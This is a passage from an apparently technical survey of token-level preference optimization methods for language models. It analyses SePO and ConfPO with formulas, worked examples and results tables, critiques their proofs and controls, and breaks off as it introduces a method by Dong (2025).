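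The two versions never differed by more than half a point in those benchmark averages, so the method of estimating *b* seems to matter little. But the benchmarks measure the finished model, and a better model doesn't necessarily have more accurate token scores. Testing the scores' accuracy directly would take a large set of responses in which people had marked the words that decided their preference.

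## Selecting tokens with a small trained scorer (SePO)

In Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), the model that scores the tokens can be much smaller than the model trained on the selected tokens. A developer trains one small model with DPO, uses it to score the whole dataset once, and then trains the large model on a fraction of the tokens.

Yang, Liu and colleagues published the method in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2025) at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, following their 2024 preprint of the same title. Both abstracts mainly claim that training on 30 percent of the tokens beats training on all of them, and that a small scorer can guide a model with up to 16.8 times as many parameters. The published abstract also claims that the method reduces GPU hours by up to 60 percent.

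To support dropping tokens, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 assign a reward to every token in 1,000 samples from two datasets. In the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, the top 35.6 percent of tokens accounted for 80 percent of the reward. In a question-answering dataset, half of the tokens accounted for more than 80 percent. So quality is fairly concentrated, at least in GPT-4's judgement. This doesn't show whether a DPO model's scores pick out the same tokens. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of scores would have been a simple first test of the DPO scores' accuracy, but the preprint doesn't include one.

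### The four steps

Yang and colleagues first train the scorer, which they call the oracle model. They fine-tune a small language model on ordinary conversations, freeze one copy as the reference model, and train another with DPO on preference pairs. The pairs need only the usual labels on whole responses.

The second step gives every token in the dataset a score:

$$s(y_t) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ora}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

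This score is the token log-ratio with the oracle in place of the policy. Yang and colleagues justify it with the derivation from Rafailov and colleagues. Like that derivation, their proof shows only that the score is one token-level reward that fits the preferences, and many others fit them equally well.

SePO then selects the *k* percent of tokens with the highest scores in the chosen response and the *k* percent with the lowest scores in the rejected response. The reasoning is that tokens DPO made more likely account for a good answer's quality, while tokens it made less likely account for a bad answer's faults. In the main experiments, *k* is 30 for both responses. Only the ranking within a response matters, so a token with a negative score can be selected from a chosen response if enough of the other tokens score lower.

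The last step trains the policy on the selected tokens, without a reference model. Writing *I* for an indicator that is one for a selected token and zero for any other, and *k* as a fraction, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat u_w-\hat u_l\big), \qquad \hat u_w = \frac{\gamma}{k\,|y_w|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} I_t^w\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

with the same expression for the rejected response. Each *û* is γ times the average log-probability of the selected tokens. The symbol γ is a scale here, like β in SimPO, and has nothing to do with SimPO's margin of the same name.

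The pair "The sum is 42, as required" and "The sum is 41, as required" can serve as an example again, with invented scores:

| Token | Score in the chosen response | Score in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "sum" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "is" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "42" or "41" | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Comma | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "as" | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| "required" | 0.3 | −0.4 |

Thirty percent of seven tokens is about two, so SePO keeps "42" and "required" in the chosen response, and "41" and "required" in the rejected one. Suppose the policy gives "42" a probability of 0.5, "41" a probability of 0.3, and "required" a probability of 0.8 in both places. With γ = 2, *û* is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 = −0.916 for the chosen response and ln 0.3 + ln 0.8 = −1.427 for the rejected one. The gap is 0.511 and the loss is 0.470. Training raises the probabilities of the two selected tokens in the chosen response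 and lowers those in the rejected one. The loss has no terms for the other ten tokens.

Because SePO divides by *k*, the coefficients of the selected tokens always add up to γ, however few there are. When SePO selects 30 percent of tokens, each one, including any chosen by mistake, gets more than three times the weight it would have if the same loss covered every token.

Selection also undoes DPO's cancellation of shared openings. The opening words have the same scores in both responses, but SePO keeps high-scoring tokens in the chosen response and low-scoring tokens in the rejected one. If "sum" had scored 2 in the example, SePO would have kept it only in the chosen response, and training would have made it more likely. That push comes from what the oracle learned on other pairs, not from any difference within this pair. SePO therefore partly copies the oracle's general tendencies into the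 policy, which could help or hurt depending on the oracle.

SePO selects a fixed share of tokens from each answer, so a rejected answer of 300 tokens contributes 90 whether it has a single false figure or is wrong from start to finish.

### The claim that a small sample gives a pessimistic oracle

To save more money, Yang and colleagues propose training the oracle on a random sample of the preference data, and they offer a theorem in support. Let *r_D* be the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO on the full dataset *D*, and *r_S* the implicit reward of one trained on a random sample *S*. According to the theorem, the average of *r_S* over all possible samples is never higher than *r_D*:

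$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[r_S(x,y)\big] \le r_D(x,y)$$

They call such an estimate pessimistic, which sounds reassuring because a reward that is too low is usually less dangerous to optimize than one that is too high.

The proof starts from the fact that a random sample has, on average, the same distribution as the full dataset. The next inference is that the policy trained on a sample must, on average, equal the policy trained on the full dataset. The rest of the proof uses Jensen's inequality: because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithms of some numbers can't exceed the logarithm of their average.

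The inference in the middle is wrong. DPO turns data into a policy in a non-linear way, so an unbiased sample doesn't give an unbiased policy. A tiny dataset is enough to show it. Suppose people compare responses A and B six times and prefer A four times. If the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.5, the DPO policy that best fits the comparisons satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\text{wins for A}}{\text{wins for B}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

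With β = 0.1, the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and B has a probability of about 0.1 percent. Removing one comparison at random takes away a win for A two times out of three, which leaves three wins against two and gives B a probability of 1.7 percent. Otherwise, A leads by four to one and B's probability is practically zero. B's average probability over the samples is 1.1 percent, almost twelve times its probability under the full data.

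In this example the final inequality still holds despite the faulty step, but with β = 2 it fails. The average log-probability of A over the samples is then −0.533, slightly above the −0.535 from the full data. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means the theorem isn't true in general.

Even a correct version of the theorem would help little with token selection, because the inequality concerns the total reward of a response, while SePO needs the order of the tokens within it. Suppose the full-data oracle gives the three tokens of a response scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A second oracle that scores them 0.0, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a lower total, but it ranks the most important token last. The inequality also describes an average over many samples, whereas a developer trains one oracle on one sample. How much data an oracle needs has to be determined by experiment, and the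 experimental results are much less encouraging than the theorem.

### Results on five policy models

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues trained two oracles on all 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. One started from TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and selected training tokens for three chat models of the LLaMA family. The other started from Pythia 1B and did the same for two larger Pythia models. The oracles scored the same pairs they were trained on, so the weakness of implicit rewards on unseen text does not affect these results.

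SePO trained each policy on 30 percent of the tokens, while the other methods, DPO, SimPO, IPO (a DPO variant) and RRHF, used all of them. RRHF ranks responses by their length-normalised probability and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Policy model | Before | DPO | RRHF | SimPO | SePO |
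|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8 | 5.72 | 4.33 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0 | 12.78 | 11.42 | 11.8 | 14.27 |
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.26 | 1.95 | 3.02 | 1.3 | 3.55 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.35 | 13.58 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 8.4 | 13.72 | 15.94 | 16.4 | 17.53 |

SePO beat the best alternative on all five models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. It also came first on Arena-Hard with every model, by one point or less. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the Arena-Hard win rates were 15.5 percent for SePO, 14.7 for SimPO and 13.48 for DPO.

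Each of these leads is weak evidence by itself. A win rate of 15 percent on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the preprint has no error bars on the main results. Chance is a less likely explanation for SePO coming first in all ten tests, even though the tests share their prompts and training data. Better tuning could still explain the results, since researchers tend to know their own method's settings best.

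SePO did less well on raw AlpacaEval win rates, where SimPO beat it on TinyLLaMA-Chat (3.7 against 3.37 percent) and on the 7-billion-parameter model (15.4 against 14.91). Yang and colleagues suggest that selection helps SePO avoid overlong answers. If a training response ends badly, for example after much repetition, the oracle may give its end-of-text token a poor score, and SePO then drops that token. SimPO and RRHF train on the end-of-text token in every response. A run that removed only the end-of-text tokens would have tested this explanation.

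SePO had the highest average MT-Bench score on every model, but no single formula produces all the preprint's averages from its category scores. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, weighting all eight categories equally gives 5.4 after DPO and 6.2 after SePO, close to the averages Yang and colleagues report. The same calculation gives 5.8 for the model before training, but they report 4.48. If the category scores are right, DPO made this model worse on MT-Bench, and SePO improved it by about 0.4 points instead of 1.8.

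SePO was the best method in 70 percent of the comparisons on assistant tasks and general questions, but in only 40 percent of those on mathematics and coding. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 3.55 on mathematics when trained with SePO, 4.1 with DPO and 4.3 with IPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.85 with SePO and 3.5 with SimPO.

Yang and colleagues think the selection itself is the cause. A proof or a program depends on an unbroken chain of steps, and a model trained on scattered tokens may not learn the chain. The selected tokens keep their full context, so the policy still conditions on every earlier step, but it gets no direct training on the steps that SePO skipped.

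The oracle may also be too weak to judge this kind of text. TinyLLaMA-Chat, which has the same size and origin as the LLaMA oracle, scored 1.45 out of 10 on mathematics before training. A model that weak at mathematics seems a poor guide to which step of a solution decided the outcome. A better oracle should fix the problem if this is the cause, whereas gaps in the training signal should be fixed by a higher selection ratio. Yang and colleagues varied both the oracle and the ratio, but measured only length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. MT-Bench also has just ten questions per category, so the deficit may be smaller than it looks.

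### Does the gain come from the selection or from the loss?

Unlike DPO, SePO drops tokens and uses a loss that averages over tokens and has no reference model. If *k* were 100 percent, the SePO loss would be the same as SimPO's with a margin of zero. On the two larger LLaMA models, SimPO closes most of the gap between DPO and SePO (5.8 of 6.6 points at 7 billion parameters, and 2.7 of 3.8 at 13 billion).

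Varying the selection ratios gives a better comparison because the loss stays the same. Yang and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent for the chosen and rejected responses on each of the three LLaMA models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.37 to 14.8 percent as both ratios increased from 10 to 50 percent, and stayed at around 14.7 percent at higher ratios.

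So training on nearly all the tokens with this loss did about as well as training on the best half, and no worse than SePO's 14.4 percent in the main results, which used 30 percent of the tokens. At this size, selection doesn't seem to have improved the model. Even the weakest setting, with a tenth of the tokens, beat DPO trained on every token, which scored 7.8 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on the top 30 percent of tokens for TinyLLaMA-Chat, or the top 50 percent for the two larger models, gives results comparable to training on all of them. This conclusion is about efficiency, and is more modest than the abstract's claim that selective training outperforms the alternatives.

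This isn't conclusive, because the highest ratio tested was 90 percent and the last 10 percent might contain the harmful tokens, such as badly placed end-of-text tokens. A run at 100 percent would settle whether it does. The Pythia results also fit the loss explanation less well. On Pythia 6.9B, SimPO scored 11.8 percent, below DPO's 12.78, while SePO reached 14.27. The loss that SePO shares with SimPO can't explain SePO's lead over SimPO, so the lead must come from selection, from dropping the margin or from tuning.

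The best evidence for selection comes from the rejected responses. TinyLLaMA-Chat improved smoothly as it was trained on more tokens from the chosen responses. But when the researchers held the chosen ratio fixed and raised the rejected ratio from 10 to 90 percent, the win rate fell for four of the five chosen ratios. They saw similar results on the larger models. They interpret this to mean that raising the probability of an irrelevant word in a good answer does little harm, whereas lowering the probability of a good word in a bad answer does a lot. The coefficients add up to γ at every ratio, so the damage can't come from a larger total weight on the rejected response, and it appears to depend on which tokens receive that weight.

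The preprint doesn't include a run with randomly selected tokens. This would be the natural control, because a random 30 percent of a response has the same average log-probability, in expectation, as the whole response. Training on it should therefore resemble training on every token, with some added noise. If a random 30 percent also took the 7-billion-parameter model to around 14 percent, the oracle would have contributed nothing to that result. This wouldn't be very surprising, because neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information.

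The nearest thing to such a control is SamPO, a method from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). SamPO keeps the DPO loss but draws the same number of tokens from each response, uniformly at random. That number, *T_m*, is the length of the shorter response:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\rho_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\rho_t(y_l), \qquad T_m=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

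Each sum runs over the sampled tokens. In DPO, a longer response contributes more terms, so the model can learn to favour responses simply because they are longer. Sampling the same number of tokens from each response reduces this effect, and it improved on DPO without any estimate of which tokens matter. A selective method can therefore beat DPO just by changing how response length affects the loss. SePO also changes this by dividing by the number of selected tokens, so its lead over DPO is weak evidence that its token scores help. The comparison with SimPO is more informative, and SePO's margins over it are about a point on the larger LLaMA models.

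### What a poor oracle does

The theorem was meant to justify training the oracle on only part of the data. To see how much is enough, Yang and colleagues trained TinyLLaMA oracles on different proportions of UltraFeedback and used each to select tokens for the three LLaMA policies. This is their most careful experiment because they averaged the results over three random samples for each proportion.

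With an oracle trained on 70 percent of the pairs, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 13.66 percent, down from 14.4 and close to SimPO's 13.58. TinyLLaMA-Chat fell below its starting level of 1.26 percent when the oracle was trained on less than 40 percent of the pairs (roughly 24,000). The 7-billion-parameter model fell below its own starting level at less than 50 percent (31,000), and the 13-billion-parameter model at less than 70 percent (43,000).

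For a policy to drop below its starting level, the oracle probably has to select the wrong tokens systematically. Every run used the same pairs and the same loss, and only the choice of tokens changed. An oracle that ranked tokens at random should give roughly the same result as training on all of them, and training on nearly all of them took the 7-billion-parameter model to about 14.7 percent. A bad oracle might give its most extreme scores to rare words and odd formatting, where log-probabilities move easily, and SePO would then train on those tokens with triple weight.

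Unseen text may add to the problem. An oracle trained on 40 percent of the pairs has to score the other 60 percent without having seen their labels, and Lin, Razin and their colleagues found that implicit rewards do worse than explicit reward models on new responses. The main experiments avoided this difficulty because the oracle had trained on every pair. The threshold also rose with policy size, and Yang and colleagues infer that stronger models need better token selection. If the threshold kept rising, a small oracle would be least reliable for the large models that offer the biggest savings, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

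The oracle's size matters as well as its data. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns from a weaker one, which usually supplies the labels. In SePO, the preference labels come from the dataset, and the weak model only chooses which tokens they apply to. Yang and colleagues tested this approach by training Pythia oracles with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters on the same data.

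With a 410-million-parameter oracle, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 6.58 percent, and the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, which has 16.8 times as many parameters as the oracle, reached 13 percent. Both results beat DPO's, the second by only 0.2 points (13 against 12.78). The largest oracle brought the 6.9-billion-parameter policy to 14.84 percent, 9.15 points more than the smallest oracle, which has 70 million parameters. The smallest oracle's result was therefore about 5.7 percent, hardly above the policy's starting point of 5.0 percent. So a scorer can be much smaller than the policy, but not arbitrarily small.

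Yang and colleagues also plotted the oracles' token scores for 5,000 chosen and 5,000 rejected responses. The two largest oracles gave more tokens very high or very low scores, while the small oracles' scores formed a bell curve, with most close together. The researchers take this as a sign that weak oracles struggle to tell important tokens from the rest. They may be right, but the wider spread could also mean that the larger models moved further from their reference models during DPO. SePO uses only the ranking of the tokens, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor would widen the spread without changing that ranking.

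A more basic mismatch between the two models is that the oracle's score depends on what its own reference model had already learned. A model with 1.1 billion parameters may have to learn to put a correct name or a clear opening sentence in its answers, and those tokens will score highly. But training on them barely changes a model with 13 billion parameters if it already writes them correctly. The larger model's remaining weaknesses may lie in tokens that the small oracle cannot score usefully.

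The scores also stay fixed while the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues object to all methods that compute token importance before or outside the training loop, because the top-scoring tokens in their own DPO run changed a lot between the early and late stages. The objection applies only partly to SePO, because its oracle finishes training before it scores the data, so the noise of the early stages should be gone. But SePO keeps training on the same tokens, and some that were useful at the start may no longer help the policy improve halfway through.

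In all the experiments, the oracle and the policy came from the same model family and used the same tokenizer. With different tokenizers, the tokens the oracle scores wouldn't match the tokens the policy trains on, and a developer would have to map the scores from one set of tokens to the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's practical use. They also lacked the resources to test a policy larger than 13 billion parameters.

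### Training a strong model on weaker data

A developer with a good chat model may only have preference data whose responses are worse than the model's own. Training on all of this data can make the model worse. Yang and colleagues tested whether training on selected tokens prevents this, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They trained LLaMA2-Chat 13B on 30 percent of the tokens, selected with a TinyLLaMA oracle.

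| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SePO | 8.4 | 8.81 | 13.63 |
| None | 7.7 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| RRHF | 7.4 | 7.82 | 11.7 |
| SimPO | 7.35 | 7.5 | 11.39 |
| DPO | 7.18 | 7.42 | 10.63 |
| IPO | 5.98 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

All four methods that train on every token lowered all three win rates, and SePO raised all three. SimPO uses a loss similar to SePO's but still made the model worse, so the loss is less likely to explain SePO's gains here than on UltraFeedback. This is probably the preprint's best evidence that selecting tokens itself helps.

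The gains over the starting model are small, though. The rise of 1.63 points on Arena-Hard is about one standard error of a single win rate, and the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.41 points. With UltraFeedback, SePO had more than doubled that win rate, to 17.53 percent. The safer conclusion is that selection kept the weak data from harming the model. Yang and colleagues recommend SePO as a highly efficient way to keep improving strong models on large amounts of such data, but one model and one dataset are limited evidence for that recommendation.

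The SePO paper attributes the decline of the other methods to over-optimization, but it doesn't report the estimated reward or the KL divergence during training, so it gives no direct evidence of this. A simpler possible explanation is that the chosen responses in HH-RLHF are worse than the model's own, so raising their probability makes the model worse from the first step, even if it never exploits errors in a reward. In that case, SePO may do better because it copies less of each poor response. DPO with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would also copy less, and either would have been a useful comparison alongside training on a random 30 percent of the tokens.

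## Selecting tokens by the model's own confidence (ConfPO)

SePO needs a second model to choose its tokens, and a poor one can leave the policy worse than it was before training. ConfPO (Confidence-guided Preference Optimization; Yoon et al., ICML 2025) instead uses the policy itself, training only on tokens to which the policy gives a relatively low probability. These probabilities are already computed for the loss, so selecting tokens adds almost no computation.

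### Keeping the tokens below the average

At each training step, ConfPO averages the token probabilities in a response and keeps the tokens at or below that average:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad I_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each response has its own threshold τ. The SimPO loss then covers only the kept tokens:

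$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ConfPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\sum_t I_t^w\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\frac{\beta}{n_l}\sum_t I_t^l\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})-\gamma\Big)$$

Here *n* is the number of kept tokens in a response, and γ is SimPO's margin.

Take "The sum is 42." as the chosen response and "The sum is 41." as the rejected one, with five tokens each and these invented probabilities:

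| Token | Probability in the chosen response | Kept | Probability in the rejected response | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | No |
| "sum" | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| "is" | 0.95 | No | 0.95 | No |
| "42" or "41" | 0.40 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |
| Full stop | 0.90 | No | 0.80 | No |
| Average (τ) | 0.67 | | 0.58 | |

With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the chosen response's reward is 2 × (ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.4)/3 = −1.41, and the rejected response's is 2 × (ln 0.5 + ln 0.05)/2 = −3.69. The gap is 2.28 and the loss is 0.16. SimPO on all five tokens would give a gap of 0.88 and a loss of 0.52, because the confident tokens have log-probabilities near zero and bring both averages closer to zero. This may be why Yoon and colleagues found that ConfPO generally works best with a lower β and a higher γ than SimPO.

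The rule has some odd effects on the shared opening. "The" has the same probability in both responses but falls below the average only in the chosen one, so training makes it more likely. "Sum" is selected in both, with a coefficient of β/3 in the chosen response and β/2 in the rejected one, so training makes it slightly less likely. Neither change is related to the wrong number, though such effects may average out over many pairs.

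### Why improbable tokens have large gradients

ConfPO is motivated by the long tail of gradient sizes. If a few tokens account for most of the learning, a developer could train on just those, but measuring each token's gradient would take a separate backward pass. Yoon and colleagues found that a token's probability could serve as a substitute that takes less computation. Throughout training, tokens with lower probabilities had larger gradients in both chosen and rejected responses, and the rank correlation was strong.

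They explain this with the identity ‖∇log π‖ = ‖∇π‖/π. A small probability π in the denominator makes the gradient larger, but the numerator also shrinks. To compare the two effects, they used Shapley values, which divide an outcome among its causes, and found that the denominator accounted for most of the variation in the gradient norm.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, give a more direct account of how a token's probability affects its gradient. A language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the score of a token with probability *p* raises its log-probability at a rate of 1 − *p*. Raising any other token's score lowers that log-probability at a rate equal to the other token's probability. Since the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, all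 these rates approach zero as *p* approaches one. Under a mild assumption about the network's layers, the researchers prove that the size of the gradient at each layer lies between two fixed multiples of 1 − *p*. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the measured size of the gradient for the whole network was also roughly proportional to 1 − *p*.

By this rule, a token with a probability of 95 percent has about one-nineteenth the gradient of a token with a probability of 5 percent. In the chosen response above, the two tokens that ConfPO drops contribute only about 9 percent of the summed gradient sizes, so removing them has little effect by itself. The change in the average has a larger effect, because SimPO divides by five and ConfPO by three, which makes each kept token's coefficient two-thirds larger.

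### Whether large gradients mark the right tokens

A large gradient doesn't mean that a token is relevant to the preference. ConfPO also selects tokens without using the preference label, so swapping the chosen and rejected labels wouldn't change which tokens it keeps in either response.

Many improbable tokens are harmless. An answer can begin with "Sure", "Certainly" or "Of course", and each has a modest probability because the others would do just as well. ConfPO will tend to keep such words. It will also tend to skip errors that the model makes with confidence. If the policy gave "41" a probability of 0.95, ConfPO would leave that token out of the loss because its probability is above the average, although it is the only mistake in the answer. Yoon and colleagues cite psycholinguistic research suggesting that less predictable words convey more information to a reader, but a word can be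 informative without making an answer better or worse.

The rule may still catch many errors at the point where they begin, because Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong phrase usually has a low probability. Yoon and colleagues illustrate ConfPO with the same sorting question that Jiang and colleagues used. ConfPO keeps the wrong final answer, "1", for training. In "22", it can keep the first digit and skip the second, which is easy to predict from the first.

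They also trained one model only on tokens with below-average confidence, another only on those above the average, and a third on all tokens. All three learned to separate the chosen from the rejected responses, at least on the tokens included in their own loss. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, training on the high-confidence tokens either didn't improve the model or made it worse, while training on the low-confidence tokens worked better than training on all of them. High-confidence tokens therefore seem to contribute little to SimPO training. The experiment can't show whether this is because their gradients are small or because they are irrelevant to the preference.

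Yang, Luo and colleagues found the same link between confidence and gradients in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each sampled answer relative to others for the same question. But they drew the opposite conclusion, that improbable tokens have too much influence. Updating only those tokens changed the confident ones more than updating the confident ones directly did. Giving improbable tokens less weight improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance on logic puzzles by 35.9 percent, while masking the confident tokens made GRPO much worse. This suggests that gradient size is a poor general guide to which tokens are useful, though it doesn't refute ConfPO, because logic puzzles have checkable answers and GRPO learns from text the model has just written.

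The direction of a gradient should matter as much as its size. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) scores each token by the inner product of its training gradient and the gradient of the loss on a small validation set, so a token with a large gradient in an irrelevant direction scores near zero. The full score also includes the token's effect on later tokens and a term for preserving the model's earlier abilities. The paper reports overall improvements of at least 1.54 points from masking low-scoring tokens in fine-tuning and preference training. This figure is for the whole method, so the contribution of direction alone is unclear. Unlike ConfPO, the method also needs validation data that represents what the developer wants.

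In rejected responses, training on improbable tokens may even do harm. Lowering one token's probability raises the others', and most of the gain goes to tokens that were already likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small Pythia model (410 million parameters) with DPO and found that log-probability fell by 26.4 for rejected responses, 11.9 for chosen responses and 27.6 for unrelated ones. Their method weakens the gradient from a rejected response once its token probabilities become very low. With this change, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by about 1.2, although the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew less than with standard DPO.

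ConfPO does nearly the reverse, concentrating its pressure on the least likely tokens of each rejected response. Mouiche and Bahi used DPO and weakened whole responses rather than single tokens, so their result may not apply to ConfPO's loss. Tracking the log-probabilities of chosen responses during ConfPO training would show whether it has the same problem.

### Results on four models

Yoon and colleagues trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The Base versions were first fine-tuned to follow instructions on a public set of conversations, then trained on preference data from UltraFeedback. The Instruct versions are the developers' own chat models, trained on preference pairs that Meng and colleagues built using PairRM's scores. The table compares ConfPO with SimPO, usually the strongest of the ten other methods in the study. Answer length on AlpacaEval is given relative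 to SimPO's.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Answer length | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | SimPO | 27.1 | 23.4 | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| Mistral Base | ConfPO | 28.9 | 26.7 | 1.01 | 16.9 |
| Mistral Instruct | SimPO | 37.0 | 37.3 | 1.00 | 21.0 |
| Mistral Instruct | ConfPO | 39.1 | 38.4 | 0.98 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 Base | SimPO | 27.0 | 25.7 | 1.00 | 21.1 |
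| Llama 3 Base | ConfPO | 28.3 | 32.7 | 1.52 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | SimPO | 48.8 | 44.4 | 1.00 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | ConfPO | 49.1 | 45.0 | 1.01 | 32.8 |

ConfPO beat SimPO in every comparison, but most of the leads are small. The length-controlled win rate rose by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the raw win rates have standard deviations of about 1.6 points. The biggest gain was seven points in raw win rate on Llama 3 Base, but the answers were also about 50% longer, and correcting for length reduces the gain to 1.3 points. The two methods practically tied on Llama 3 Instruct.

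Unequal tuning may explain part of the difference. Yoon and colleagues searched a grid of three values of β and six of γ for ConfPO, but retrained SimPO with its published settings. The result also depends on the threshold. When the threshold was the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the ordinary average, ConfPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral Base was 27.2 percent, practically the same as SimPO's. A fixed threshold of 0.6 gave 28.2 percent.

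The Arena-Hard results need more caution. The paper lists the same 95 percent confidence interval for ConfPO on all four models, 15.1 to 18.0 percent, even though its win rates go up to 32.8 percent. This looks like a copying error. SimPO's win rates on the two Base models also fall outside their intervals, at 13.8 percent for an interval of 15.1 to 18.0 and 21.1 percent for an interval of 21.6 to 25.4. If those intervals are right and the win rates are wrong, SimPO's actual win rates would be near the midpoints, about 16.6 and 23.5 percent, and ConfPO's leads would shrink from about three points to less than one.

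Using a different judge can also change the results. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated the Llama 3 Base models that Meng and colleagues released, some of which were baselines for ConfPO. With GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge, every preference-trained model it tested scored below the original model, before preference training, whereas in Yoon and colleagues' results every preference-trained version of that model scored above it.

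At the start of training, ConfPO kept about 40 percent of the tokens for both Base models. The share rose gradually to 45 percent for Mistral and 49 percent for Llama 3, and the kept tokens were spread almost evenly throughout the responses. A threshold set at the average always leaves some tokens below it, even if every probability is above 0.9. The share depends only on how lopsided the probabilities are, so the rise doesn't mean that more tokens became important.

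### The random-selection control

Unlike the SePO preprint, the ConfPO paper includes a control that keeps the same share of tokens but chooses them at random. It evaluates both Base models under this control on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Tokens in the loss | Mistral Base, length-controlled (%) | Llama 3 Base, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Below-average probability (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |

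Selecting tokens at random lowered the win rate by three to four points compared with training on every token, so ConfPO's gains don't come from training on fewer tokens. Selecting by confidence beat random selection by 5.6 points on Mistral and 4.3 on Llama 3. It beat training on every token, the comparison that matters more to a developer, by only 1.8 and 1.3 points.

The control also gives some support to SePO's token selection, which matched nearly all-token training with half the tokens. Random tokens trained the models clearly worse than whole responses did, so it is less likely that any half of the tokens would have given SePO the same result, although SePO used different models and data.

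But this control doesn't establish the central claim, that the tokens ConfPO selects are more relevant to the preference than the rest. ConfPO keeps the tokens with large gradients, while random selection drops more than half of them, so random selection may have done worse only because it lost more of the learning signal. A fairer control would draw random tokens with the same distribution of gradient sizes as ConfPO's. Yoon and colleagues also don't report tuning β, γ or the learning rate separately for the random version.

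### The DPO version and the test for over-optimization

The same rule works with DPO. The DPO version keeps the log-ratios of tokens to which the policy gives a below-average probability, and sums them without dividing by their number. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1 to 23.3 percent on Mistral Base and from 25.4 to 29.4 percent on Llama 3 Base. These gains are about three times the gains over SimPO, and on Llama 3 the DPO version beat the main version, which scored 28.3 percent.

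Some of the extra gain may come from reducing the effect of response length. In ordinary DPO, a 300-token response contributes 100 more terms than a 200-token one, but only 40 more if ConfPO keeps 40 percent of each. Yoon and colleagues tested random token selection only with SimPO. SamPO improved on DPO by using random tokens, which suggests that the random control could do better with DPO than it did with SimPO.

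To test for over-optimization, the researchers trained the two Base models with many different settings and plotted answer quality against KL divergence from the starting model. For both models, ConfPO produced better answers than SimPO at the same divergence. The researchers conclude that ConfPO uses KL divergence more efficiently and so reduces over-optimization.

The plots support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A method can be better than another at every level of divergence and still decline as early and as steeply. To show less over-optimization, ConfPO's quality would have to keep improving, or fall more slowly, where SimPO's quality drops while its training reward rises. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs further analysis.

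The ConfPO paper's explanation is that the method avoids pointless changes to unimportant tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because the tokens ConfPO drops have the smallest gradients and so should use little of the KL budget anyway. Most of the waste would come from tokens that change the model a lot without affecting quality, such as an arbitrary opening word, and ConfPO tends to keep those.

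### Selecting tokens by the gap to a stronger model

Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, also uses the current policy to select tokens, but compares it with another model. For a token in the chosen response, the score is

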